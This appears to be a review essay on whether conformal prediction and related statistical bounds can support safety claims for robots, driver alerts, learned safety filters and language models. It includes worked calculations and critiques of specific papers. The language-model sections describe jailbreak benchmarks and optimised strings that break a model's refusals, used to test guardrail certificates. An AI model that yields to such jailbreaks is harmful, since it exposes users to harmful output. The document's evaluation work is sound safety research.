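# Uncertainty quantification as safety assurance for AI systems: what calibrated intervals and prediction sets can and cannot show

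## What a calibrated interval or prediction set promises

Uncertainty quantification attaches a measure of doubt to a predictive model's output. The measure may be a probability, an interval around a number, or a set of possible answers. People want it most where a model's errors can injure someone, as in driving or medical diagnosis, because an ordinary neural network produces an answer for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, write that the person in charge may not question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, but can step in before a decision is made if the model reports high uncertainty.

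Researchers can produce such a measure in several ways. They can train a group of networks and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty (an ensemble), or put a probability distribution over a network's internal weights and carry it through to the prediction (Bayesian inference). Conformal prediction instead takes any trained model and uses fresh labelled examples to work out how wide the margin of error has to be. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare these approaches and find that nobody can verify an ensemble's uncertainty estimate for a given input, and that exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation to run on modern networks, while the approximations used in its place lose its guarantee. Conformal prediction keeps a mathematical guarantee, subject to an assumption about the data, which is why papers on robots and language models cite it when they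 argue that a system is safe.

### Probabilities and sets

Rudner and Toner explain calibrated probabilities using a classifier that reads a scan of a patient's eye and outputs the chance of retinal disease. If the classifier is calibrated, eight in ten of the eyes it gave an 80% chance are diseased, as are half of those it gave a 50% chance.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where X is the scan, f(X) is the classifier's number and Y = 1 means disease. The number must match the rate of disease among all patients given that number, not the probability of disease for each patient individually. A classifier that gives every patient the overall rate of disease in the population is therefore perfectly calibrated, though it is useless for deciding whom to treat.

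A neural network's raw scores are often not even calibrated. Training rewards accurate outputs, and Rudner and Toner see no particular reason to believe that a score of 99.9% is right more often than a score of 95%. A common repair is to sort held-out cases into bins by score and replace the scores in each bin with the frequency of disease observed in that bin.

A prediction set is another way to express doubt. Rudner and Toner's example is a forecast range that has a 95% chance of containing the day's highest temperature. A range of 82–88°F indicates more doubt than one of 83–85°F. When the answer is a label, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, the set is a short list of labels.

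So a calibrated probability leaves the answer alone and lets the number vary from case to case, whereas a prediction set comes with a number that the user picks beforehand, and it is the answer that stretches or shrinks. The user picks the permitted miss rate, α. Setting α = 0.10 requests sets that contain the truth at least 90% of the time. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. "Calibrated" describes a probability that matches observed frequencies, but the "calibration set" of the next few paragraphs is a batch of data, and conformal prediction needs one whether or not the model's probabilities are calibrated.)

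### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. In its original, "full" form, the user has to retrain the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a large network. Most people use the split version, which dates from 2002 and needs only one round of training.

1. Train the model on one body of data. Then take n labelled examples that played no part in the training. These are the calibration set.
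2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. Compute it for the true answer of each of the n examples.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new input, score every candidate answer and keep each one whose score is no higher than the threshold. The answers that remain are the prediction set.

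With n = 99 and α = 0.10, step 3 gives 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose the model forecasts temperature, the score is the absolute error, and the 90th smallest error over 99 held-out days is 3°F. If tomorrow's forecast is 85°F, the prediction set contains every temperature within 3°F of it, which is the interval from 82°F to 88°F.

That interval has the same width every day, which is a poor fit if spring weather is harder to forecast than summer weather. The usual remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how noisy that day is, so the interval widens on days when the estimate is high. The user can choose any score, and that choice almost entirely determines how useful the sets are.

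For labels, a simple score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a photograph 0.55 for "fox squirrel", 0.30 for "marmot" and small probabilities for other labels, the set contains those two labels. If the model spreads its probability evenly over twenty labels, at 0.05 each, the set is empty, which the guarantee permits even though it looks like a malfunction.

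The "+1" in step 3 is easy to overlook, but omitting it can leave coverage slightly below the target. With 100 calibration examples, a user who took the 90th smallest score would get coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%. The formula gives ⌈90.9⌉, so it selects the 91st. With only eight examples, it calls for the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. By convention, the threshold is then infinite and the procedure returns every possible answer. This meets the coverage target but gives no information about which answer is correct.

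### The theorem and what it averages

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee in one line. Write X for the new input, Y for its true answer and C(X) for the prediction set. Then

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The probability in the middle is the marginal coverage. The lower limit holds for any model, any score and any distribution of the data, at any n. The upper limit requires that no two scores tie, which a user can ensure by adding a little random noise to the scores. In the example with n = 99, the limits are 90% and 91%, and without ties the coverage is exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) = 90/100.

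The one assumption about the data is exchangeability. This means that for any collection of values, all the orders in which they could have appeared are equally likely (Shafer and Vovk, 2008, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from a fixed source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck, though they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left. Temperatures recorded from March to June are not exchangeable, because the high values tend to come late.

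The theorem follows almost directly from exchangeability. Each of the 99 calibration examples and the new case has a score for its true answer, even though nobody knows the new case's true answer yet. The model was finished before any of these examples were used, so if the examples are exchangeable, their scores are too. When the 100 scores are ranked from smallest to largest, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The procedure keeps the true answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when it is among the first 90 in the ranking. The probability of this is 90/100. For general n, the same argument gives a probability of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and, because rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1).

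This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The procedure then returns a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the truth at the promised rate. A bad model therefore makes the sets less precise but does not reduce coverage. The calibration data must, however, be separate from the training data. A model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so a threshold computed from their scores would be too low.

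The 90% is an average over two random draws, the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new case. If a thousand laboratories each collected their own 99 examples, computed a threshold and tested it on a single new case, about 900 of them would find the true value inside their set. A laboratory that computes a threshold once and uses it a million times has its own long-run rate, somewhat above or below 90% depending on which 99 examples it collected. The theorem also does not guarantee 90% for any particular input or type of input, which would be a stronger property called conditional coverage.

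The coverage guarantee also applies to one case at a time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the scores, the chance that the sets for m independent cases all contain the truth approaches (1−α)^m as the calibration set grows. At α = 0.10, that chance is only about 35% for ten cases.

Shafer and Vovk repeat a warning that users of confidence intervals have heard since the 1930s. The 95% in a 95% prediction set describes the procedure before anyone sees the data, and it may not hold for the particular set the procedure returns. They explain that before seeing any examples, a person could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that the set will contain the truth, but might want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set. With only two possible labels, for example, a valid procedure can return a set that contains both, which is certain to be right, or an empty set, which is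 certain to be wrong. In the setting Shafer and Vovk prefer, the true label arrives after each prediction and joins the data before the next one. The errors are then independent, and the share of correct predictions settles near 95% or above. They consider this useful to know even when nobody can assert a 95% probability for the prediction at hand.

Coverage counts every miss equally, which doesn't suit some tasks. If the answer is a map of all the pixels in an image that show a vehicle, almost any output will have some pixel wrong. Risk control extends coverage to such cases. The user chooses a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the set grows, such as the share of vehicle pixels that the system failed to mark. The procedure then sets the size of the output so that the expected loss on a new case is at most α. This guarantee averages over the same two draws as coverage and also assumes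 exchangeability. Ordinary coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

### From coverage to a safety claim

Unlike a calibrated interval or prediction set, a safety claim specifies a hazard (an event that does harm), the environment in which the system will run, and a tolerable rate for the harm. It also includes an argument, backed by evidence, that the system stays within that rate in that environment. Engineers call the written version a safety case.

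For a robot that carries goods around a warehouse, the hazard is that it strikes a person. The environment might be a lit, marked floor with people on foot and a speed limit for the robot, and the tolerable rate might be one strike per million hours of operation. The safety argument would have to cover the brakes and sensors, as well as the software that predicts where people are about to walk.

Now suppose this software uses split conformal prediction with α = 0.10 to draw a region around each predicted position. If the data are exchangeable, the region will contain the person's actual position at least 90% of the time, averaged over calibration sets and new cases. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model being accurate. But it limits the rate of misses per prediction, while the engineers' claim is about strikes per hour. A miss doesn't always lead to a strike, since the person may, for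 example, be walking away from the robot. The guarantee also reflects conditions in the warehouse only through the calibration examples.

By what further premises, then, does "the set contains the truth 90% of the time" become "the system is safe"? An argument that runs from the first statement to the second needs at least four, whether or not its author writes them down:

1. The dangerous cases are covered too. The sets contain the truth often enough in the situations where a miss could hurt someone, as well as on average.
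2. The data suffice. The calibration set is large enough to support a miss rate as low as the safety claim requires.
3. Use resembles calibration. The cases that the system meets in service are exchangeable with the calibration examples, or near enough.
4. The covered event is the harm. Bounding the rate at which the set misses the truth, or the average of the chosen loss, also bounds the rate at which the hazard occurs.

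## The view that coverage can guarantee safe motion

Someone who has a prediction set can prepare for everything in it. Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, gives the example of a pandemic forecast, where an interval with 99% confidence lets a local health facility plan for the worst case, which a single predicted number of cases does not. Roboticists apply the same reasoning to space. If a region contains the pedestrian's actual position and the robot stays outside the region, the robot cannot hit the pedestrian. If the robot always stays outside the regions, collisions can therefore be no more frequent than the regions' failures to contain the pedestrian. This argument is the main reason people in robotics and control readily call coverage a safety guarantee.

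### Giving up exhaustive proof

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey this work in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction: Practical safety guarantees for autonomous systems*. By "practical" they mean that a method scales to complex systems with learned parts, comes with a formal guarantee, and is "easy to understand and extend, even for a novice in the field".

Proponents of this view argue against an older and stricter ideal, exhaustive verification, in which an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property of the output, and an algorithm checks that the property holds for every input in the set. For neural networks this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Complete algorithms, which always reach the correct answer, scale poorly to large networks. Faster algorithms overestimate the range of outputs a network can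 produce, so they may fail to certify a network that does satisfy the property. Both kinds need a mathematical description of the network, and many work only for particular architectures. Verifying a self-driving car is harder still because of sensor noise and other people's behaviour.

The conformal alternative treats the network as a black box. The engineer draws n inputs, runs the network on each and records how far the output lies outside the permitted set, using negative numbers for outputs inside it. The network passes if the usual threshold, computed with these numbers as nonconformity scores, is below zero. Lindemann and colleagues try this on a network that predicts a small vehicle's position ten time steps ahead, where the permitted set is a disc around the position calculated from basic physics. At α = 0.05, the average threshold was below zero whether they used 100, 500 or 1,000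 calibration inputs.

A pass from an exhaustive verifier covers every input. A conformal pass is weaker, because it means only that the probability that the network passes and the next output still violates the property is at most α. This probability is defined over the distribution from which the engineer drew the inputs. That distribution may come with the problem, as with real camera images, or the engineer may have chosen it, for instance by sampling uniformly from a range. Lindemann and colleagues advise readers to check carefully which of the two they have. They also acknowledge that the guarantee averages over calibration samples, writing, "This limitation is unavoidable with statistical techniques".

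### From a covered path to a collision bound

The central inference is short enough to work through in full. Suppose that the warehouse robot from the previous section has a trip of 20 time steps to make while a person walks nearby. A trajectory predictor, trained on other data, gives a predicted position ê_t for each step t. The person's real position will be e_t. The engineers have recordings of 99 earlier walks, and for each of them they compute the largest error over the whole trip:

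R = max ‖e_t − ê_t‖, taken over t = 1, …, 20.

With α = 0.05, the conformal threshold r is the 95th smallest of these 99 numbers. Suppose r is 0.6 metres. If the new walk is exchangeable with the recorded ones, with probability at least 95% the person stays within 0.6 metres of the predicted position at all 20 steps.

Now the planner looks for a route. Suppose that the robot touches the person only if their centres come closer than 0.5 metres. The planner demands that the robot's position x_t be at least 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 metres from ê_t at every step. On any trip where the prediction stays within its radius, the triangle inequality gives

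‖x_t − e_t‖ ≥ ‖x_t − ê_t‖ − ‖e_t − ê_t‖ ≥ 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5,

so there is no contact. Contact requires the prediction to be off by more than 0.6 metres at some step, and the probability of that is at most 5%. The real collision rate could be far lower, since a person who strays from the predicted path will usually stray somewhere harmless.

Calibrating on the largest error over the trip avoids having to add up the chances of a miss at each step. If an engineer calibrated each of the 20 steps separately at 5%, those chances would add up to 100%, which gives no useful bound. To get back to 5% for the whole trip, each step would need a miss rate of 5%/20 = 0.25%. A finite threshold exists only when the number of calibration walks n is at least (1 − α)/α, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and 399 for 0.25%. Lindemann and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated pedestrians, with 596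 calibration walks and predictions over 2.5 seconds. Separate calibration produced regions that contained the whole path 99.4% of the time, against a target of 95%, so they were larger than necessary. Regions based on the single largest-error score contained it 94.6% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues also rescale the error at each step before taking the maximum, because predictions get worse with time and the last step would otherwise set the radius for all the others. With several pedestrians, the maximum is taken over people as well as steps.

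The engineers rely on exchangeability when they read r off the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues assume the stronger condition that all the walks are independent draws from one distribution. In the basic theorem, this distribution does not depend on the robot's route, so pedestrians do not react to the robot. The geometric step assumes that the robot moves exactly as its equations of motion predict and that its sensors measure everyone's current position without error. Finally, the theorem applies only if the planner finds a route. In a narrow aisle with three people in it, circles of 1.1 metres may leave no gap.

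Planning the whole trip at the start makes this last problem worse, because the circles for distant steps are large. The survey also describes a robot that predicts and replans at every step. It carries out only the first move of each plan, so only the one-step-ahead errors count. The engineers calibrate the largest of these errors over the trip, and the same argument gives the same 5% with smaller circles. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the replanning robot took a less cautious path than one that fixed its route in advance, and it avoided the predicted regions too.

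The drawback is that a route must now exist at every step, and finding one at step 1 does not ensure there will be one at step 10, because the later predictions are not known in advance. Lindemann and colleagues cite a solution for planners whose horizon shrinks as the trip goes on, and call the general problem open. They also mention a practical remedy of adding slack to the constraint, so that the planner can breach the margin but incurs a penalty. This presumably keeps the robot from freezing, but on a trip where the planner uses the slack, the inequality above fails and the collision bound no longer follows.

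Real sensors make the problem harder. A camera's images depend on where the robot goes, which depends on the error region that engineers computed from earlier camera data. Errors recorded under one controller may therefore misrepresent the errors under the next. Some groups address this by calibrating separately at each point of a fine grid of positions and assuming that the sensor's output changes smoothly between them. Lindemann and colleagues report some progress, but nobody yet has a general way to build a controller whose guarantee covers everything from the sensors to the robot's motion.

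### Warnings calibrated on dangerous episodes

The 5% in the warehouse is an average over all trips, including those on which nobody comes near the robot. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2021, remove the easy cases from the average. They design warning systems, for example one that alerts a driver when another car is about to come too close. Write D for the true distance to the nearest car a few seconds from now and d for the distance below which the situation counts as unsafe. They require

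P(warning | D < d) ≥ 1 − α.

The system fails to warn in at most a fraction α of the situations that turn out to be dangerous. This guarantee builds in the previous section's premise that the dangerous cases are covered too, instead of leaving it to be argued later.

The system cannot measure D in advance, so it uses a prediction from a simulator or a trajectory model, which may be poor. To calibrate the prediction, the engineers collect past episodes that did become dangerous and record the distance the model had predicted in each. With 30 such episodes and α = 0.05, the system warns unless the predicted distance is larger than in all 30. By the ranking argument of the previous section, a new dangerous episode has the largest predicted distance of the 31 with probability 1/31, so the system misses about 3.2% of dangerous episodes on average.

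This calculation doesn't use safe episodes, so its result doesn't depend on how common danger is, and engineers may deliberately collect more dangerous episodes than a normal drive would contain. But the sample cannot be too small. Luo and colleagues prove that with n dangerous episodes, a system that works by ranking predictions must raise a false alarm in at least a fraction 1 − (n + 1)α of safe situations. With nine episodes and α = 0.05, that is at least half of them.

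The researchers tested the driver alert on recorded driving from nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds each, from Boston and Singapore) and Lyft (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each). An off-the-shelf model, Trajectron++, predicted where the other road users would go. The distance measure treated a car straight ahead as closer than one at the side. Because moments within a scene resemble each other, the researchers took only one trajectory per scene, and they repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data. Although the calibration sets held only about 50 to 70 dangerous episodes, the share of missed alarms stayed within the theoretical limit throughout, and on nuScenes the share of false alarms was well below 1%.

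The random splits make calibration and test data exchangeable by construction, so the limit was bound to hold on average. The low false-alarm rate is more informative because no theorem guarantees it. Luo and colleagues also measure how much the missed-alarm rate varied between splits, to see whether failures cluster. On the Lyft data at α = 0.06 the variance was 0.0014, which they call very low, but the standard deviation is then 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the 6% target. Independent misses would produce roughly this much variation with about 50 dangerous episodes on each side of the split, so the figure supports their claim that failures were not strongly correlated. With this much variation, a missed-alarm rate of 10% on a single split would not be unusual.

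The second experiment involved a robot arm with a two-finger gripper. A published network estimates the probability that a proposed grasp will succeed, and the warning system should issue an alert before a grasp that will fail. The results below are from simulated attempts with synthetic objects, again over 100 random splits.

| Permitted share of missed failures (α) | Missed failures | False alarms on good grasps |
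|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

Then Luo and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The rate of missed failures stayed within the limit, but the system now gave a false alarm on 90 to 95% of good grasps. Anyone who reads "provable 5% miss rate" on a data sheet also needs to know the false-alarm rate, because a useless predictor can meet the same guarantee, and drivers will presumably switch off an alarm that sounds constantly.

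### The comparison with PAC bounds

Luo and colleagues present "provable safety assurances with very little data" as their main advance. They contrast their method with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds. A PAC bound limits the long-run miss rate of the particular system deployed, but allows a probability δ that an unlucky calibration sample makes the bound fail. They say the number of dangerous episodes needed is proportional to 1/α for conformal calibration and to 1/α² for a PAC bound.

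Their derivation of the second figure starts from a fixed warning threshold tested on n dangerous episodes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, bounds how far the true miss rate could lie above the observed one. This margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Even with no observed misses, it must not exceed α, so n must be at least ln(1/δ)/(2α²), or 600 episodes for α = δ = 0.05. For the conformal rule, they recommend about 1.5/α − 1 episodes, or roughly 30.

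The two numbers mean different things, as Luo and colleagues say. The 3.2% for the system calibrated on 30 episodes is an average over calibration samples. If the episodes are independent and there are no ties, a manufacturer who calibrates once on 30 episodes has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of shipping a system whose long-run miss rate exceeds the stated 5%.

The gap in sample size is also narrower than 1/α against 1/α². Counts of rare events fluctuate much less than counts of moderately frequent ones, so the Hoeffding margin, which Luo and colleagues call the tightest possible up to constants, is that tight only for moderately frequent events. Lindemann and colleagues list a variant of conformal prediction that holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration samples and has the margin √(2α ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n. When α is small, this variant also needs data only in proportion to 1/α.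 The simple rule that takes the largest predicted distance as its threshold needs no inequality. Its long-run miss rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so n only has to be large enough to bring this below δ.

| Permitted miss rate | Average guarantee, as Luo and colleagues recommend | Guarantee with δ = 0.05, exact calculation | Guarantee with δ = 0.05, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | 59 | 600 |
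| 1% | 149 | 299 | 14,979 |

At these settings, the stronger guarantee requires about twice as many dangerous episodes (59 instead of 29), not the twenty or a hundred times as many that one would expect from the Hoeffding column. An engineer who can find 29 dangerous episodes can often find 59. The stronger guarantee also produces some extra false alarms, because the largest of 59 predicted distances tends to be larger than the largest of 29. Lowering the threshold would require still more data.

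A better argument for the conformal guarantee is that it allows for dependence between the moments of a drive. The usual PAC bounds assume that the cases a system meets in use are independent, which successive moments of one drive are not. The conformal argument only requires each moment, taken singly, to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, and a moment from a randomly chosen drive can satisfy that even when the moments around it are similar. The misses may then come in clusters. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to a driver who will face one emergency at most and more to a company with a large fleet, and they conclude that "having some (conformal) guarantee is better than none". That seems right, provided the company is also told that misses may cluster.

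### Certifying a learned safety filter

Both approaches so far calibrate a prediction of what other people or objects will do. With a safety filter, the question is whether the machine's own emergency manoeuvre works. The filter leaves an ordinary controller in charge and hands over to a backup controller when danger is near. It decides when to switch by using a value function, which gives, for each state, the smallest safety margin the machine would have from then on if it did its best to stay safe. A value of zero or less means that the machine can no longer avoid failure. The computation needed to find this function exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so engineers train a neural network to approximate it, and the network may overestimate the safety margin.

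In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use conformal prediction twice to deal with this. To calibrate the switch to the backup controller, they first simulate that controller from each of 10,000 states and measure how much the network overestimated the margin the controller achieved. The filter then subtracts the conformal threshold on these overestimates from the network's value for the next state, and hands over control if the result is zero or less.

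The test was a single simulated task, in which a car has to overtake a slower vehicle on a highway while another comes towards it. The ordinary controller drives ahead and ignores the other two vehicles. Without a filter, it collided or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and with α = 0.06 the resulting filters reduced violations to between 2% and 22%. They also combined the five into an ensemble that follows whichever network outputs the highest discounted value. The ensemble's violation rate was 4% or 6%, depending on how often the car could switch between the networks' backup controllers. The best single network's rate was 2%, but with 50 runs the difference between 2% and 4% is one run.

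Violations did not fall steadily in the experiments as α was reduced, even though a smaller α makes the discount larger and the filter quicker to intervene. The worst of the five networks had the largest discount. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of runs and partly to the filter itself. When the filter intervenes early, the backup controller has to drive from positions far from any danger, which it seldom met in training, and it can behave erratically there. The calibration therefore changed the behavior of the system it was meant to describe. Tabbara and colleagues also acknowledge that the exchangeability assumption behind this first guarantee "may be violated due to distribution shift".

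Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction a second time to try to repair this. They freeze the complete system, including its discounts and switching rule, run it N times from random starting states, and count the k runs that end in a violation. The score is now the worst margin over a whole run, and the claim also covers whole runs: with high probability, "the system will not enter the failure set at any time". Because the runs come from the finished system, the filter's behaviour can no longer disrupt the calibration. The certificate is a Beta distribution over possible safety rates, with parameters N − k and k + 1, which narrows as N grows. They plot these distributions for the ensemble and do not single out one certified level.

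The ensemble failed in two of the 50 test runs, so the paper's formula for the average guarantee, (N − k)/(N + 1), gives 48/51, or 94%. If the certificate may have at most a δ = 0.05 chance of being wrong, the guarantee is about 88%.

The proof sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), which the engineers know only after they have counted the failures, but the conformal theorem requires α to be fixed beforehand. The 88% figure still holds, because the lower end of the same Beta curve is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a textbook confidence limit for a success rate in repeated independent trials. The certificate therefore depends little on conformal prediction and mostly on counting crashes in a simulator. It applies to cars that start where the simulator would have put them, among vehicles that hold their lane and speed as the simulated ones do.

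## The view that a language model's errors and harmful outputs can be bounded

Researchers who want a safety guarantee for a language model try to limit how often its replies are wrong or harmful, since it has no physical distance from people to maintain, as a robot does. The data are easy to collect. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random according to a list of probabilities, so an engineer can request as many replies as the budget allows, have a grader mark them, and apply the statistics of repeated trials.

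Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, argue that the usual defences, such as training on human feedback and filtering the output, put no provable limit on risk and are unsuitable where strict safety is required. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, add that training makes harmful replies rarer without ruling them out. Both groups want to quantify the risk, but Kang and colleagues average over many prompts, while Nazeri and colleagues study one prompt sent repeatedly.

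### A filter that comes with a certificate

C-SafeGen pairs the language model with a guardrail, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs probabilities for "safe" and for categories of harm such as violence. A conventional guardrail waits for the finished reply and then passes or blocks it. This one intervenes while the language model is still writing:

1. The language model writes until a full stop or line break becomes likely enough and the passage has reached a minimum length. The system treats this point as the end of a claim.
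2. The guardrail scores the text so far.
3. If "safe" does not lead every category of harm by a chosen margin, the system deletes the latest claim, returns to the end of the previous one and lets the model try again.
4. If the model gets stuck, the system perturbs the stored intermediate results of its computation, for example by adding noise, so that it writes something different.

Kang and colleagues state a theorem that, without step 4, the system produces acceptable replies in the same proportions as the unfiltered model would. This appears to be a mistake. Suppose a reply opens with claim A or claim B, each with probability one half, and the guardrail accepts both openings. After A it accepts one continuation in ten, and after B it accepts all of them. One in eleven of the unfiltered model's acceptable replies then opens with A. But the filter deletes only the latest claim, so half of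 the filtered replies open with A. The error does not affect the risk certificate, which treats the finished system as a black box. However, the filter can hold the model to an opening from which most continuations are unsafe.

To compute the certificate, Kang and colleagues run the system on n calibration prompts and average a risk score over the replies. For a reply y to a prompt x, the score is

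R(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y),

where G is the guardrail's own probability. "Safety risk" here therefore means the guardrail's score, and a harmful reply that the guardrail rates as safe adds almost nothing to it. From the average score they compute two upper confidence bounds, one from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and one from a related inequality by Bentkus, and keep the smaller. With 200 prompts, an average score of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the result is about 0.093.

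C-SafeGen can certify only the average score on prompts like those in the calibration set. Its printed theorem, P[R(x, y) ≤ bound] ≥ 1 − δ, could be read as a guarantee about the next prompt, but the proof in the appendix supports only a bound on E[R], the average over prompts and replies, because it relies on Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities, which concern averages. Suppose that half of all replies score 0 and the other half score 0.2. With enough calibration prompts, the bound settles just above the average of 0.1, so half of all replies exceed it, however small δ is.

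Kang and colleagues tested the filter on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests. They added to each request a string that an automated search had optimised to break the model's refusals. The filter had the lowest average risk on both benchmarks and for both sizes of Llama model, and the certified bounds were just above the average risk on test prompts. When they asked for settings with a certified risk of at most 0.10, the risk stayed below 0.10 for every setting they tried. A reply took about 7 seconds, or under 5 if the system stored its results for claims it had already approved. Drawing ten replies and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds and had a higher average risk.

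Some of this advantage is built in, because the filter deletes whatever the guardrail scores badly, and the same guardrail supplies the risk score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality and that new attack strategies could undermine it.

### The odds for a single prompt

Nazeri and colleagues try to bound the probability that a model's reply to a fixed prompt is harmful. Their method accepts any grader that labels text harmful or harmless, including a person. In most of their experiments, the grader is a short list of forbidden words.

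They compute the upper bound with the Clopper–Pearson method, which also gives the confidence limit behind the simulated-driving certificate in the previous section. The engineer draws n independent replies and counts the k harmful ones. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer harmful replies would turn up with probability only δ/2. (The other half of δ goes to the lower limit.) When k = 0, the upper limit is

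1 − (δ/2)^(1/n).

At δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt is about 26% if all twelve replies are harmless, and 3.8% if all 95 are. Nazeri and colleagues allowed about 1,000 tokens for each experiment, and their upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4% where no harmful reply appeared. Lowering the limit to one in ten thousand would take about 37,000 harmless replies in a row for that one prompt.

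The lower limit is zero whenever k = 0, so a harm that never appears in the sample could, statistically, be impossible. Nazeri and colleagues get a tighter lower limit from the same budget by using the model's token probabilities. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful passage begins with three tokens of probability 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, the model writes that beginning once in 10,000 replies on average. If the grader already labels those three tokens harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, and p is at least 0.0001. The search adds up the probabilities of the separate harmful beginnings it finds. The sum cannot exceed p, because any beginning the search misses would only add to it.

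This lower bound holds with certainty and needs no δ. To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies, then first explore branches that are probable and resemble the harmful examples. If this heuristic works badly, the lower bound is smaller but still correct. The method requires access to the token probabilities and assumes that a reply that begins harmfully stays harmful whatever follows. This is true by construction if a list of forbidden words defines harm, but not if a human reader judges a reply that makes a false claim and then refutes it. Kang and colleagues make the same assumption about their guardrail.

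A lower bound above zero proves that the model can produce the harm, which matters to a company with many users. For one prompt to a small Llama model, Nazeri and colleagues got no harmful replies by sampling, which put an upper limit of 4.9% on the probability of one, while the search gave a lower bound of about 6 in ten million. If ten million people sent that prompt, the company should expect at least about six harmful replies. The search also finds harmful replies, which engineers can use to retrain the model.

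The range from 0.00006% to 4.9% is wide, and a tiny lower bound doesn't imply that the true rate is tiny. In one experiment with a larger Llama model, about 9% of the sampled replies were harmful and the Clopper–Pearson interval was 2.4% to 20.7%, but the search gave a lower bound of only 4 in a billion. When harmful replies are common, plain sampling finds them much faster than the search does.

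### How many replies before an unsafe one

Nobody can draw thousands of replies to every prompt that users might send, so Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, train a model to predict from the prompt alone how many replies it takes to get an unsafe one. For each prompt X, they want a lower bound L(X) such that T, the position of the first unsafe reply, satisfies T ≥ L(X) with probability at least 1 − α.

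The bound is usually far below the average waiting time. If a prompt elicits a toxic reply once in 1,000 tries, the average wait is 1,000 replies, but there is a 10% chance that at least one of the first 105 is toxic. At α = 0.10, the bound for this prompt should therefore be about 105.

Calibrating these bounds takes a lot of computation, because checking a bound of 105 on a single calibration prompt can take 105 replies. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a trial ends before all the patients have died, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods. They randomly select calibration prompts, drawing the full number of replies for those selected and none for the rest. A prompt with a one-in-two chance of selection counts double if selected, so the weighted results still estimate the miss rate over all prompts. Since large weights make this estimate erratic, they cap the number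 of replies per prompt and choose selection probabilities that keep the average weight as low as the sampling budget permits. They then use the largest bounds whose estimated miss rate is no more than α.

Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, a coverage of

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n),

where γ is the largest weight. They tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. A small Llama model completed the first half of each sentence, and an automatic classifier marked the completion as toxic or not. With a fifth of the prompts for calibration and γ = 2, the square root comes to 4.4 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The theorem therefore guarantees about 85.6% coverage when the target is 90%. The measured coverage was close to 90% at every budget they tried, and it varied little over five repetitions.

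This guarantee also averages over prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that users cannot expect 90% coverage among prompts chosen for their especially high or low bounds. This weakens their suggestion to use the bounds to decide which prompts need more careful checks. They also assume that future prompts are drawn independently from the same source as the calibration prompts, and they say this assumption may fail for jailbreak attacks and for ordinary users whose habits change.

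### Meeting an error target by withholding answers

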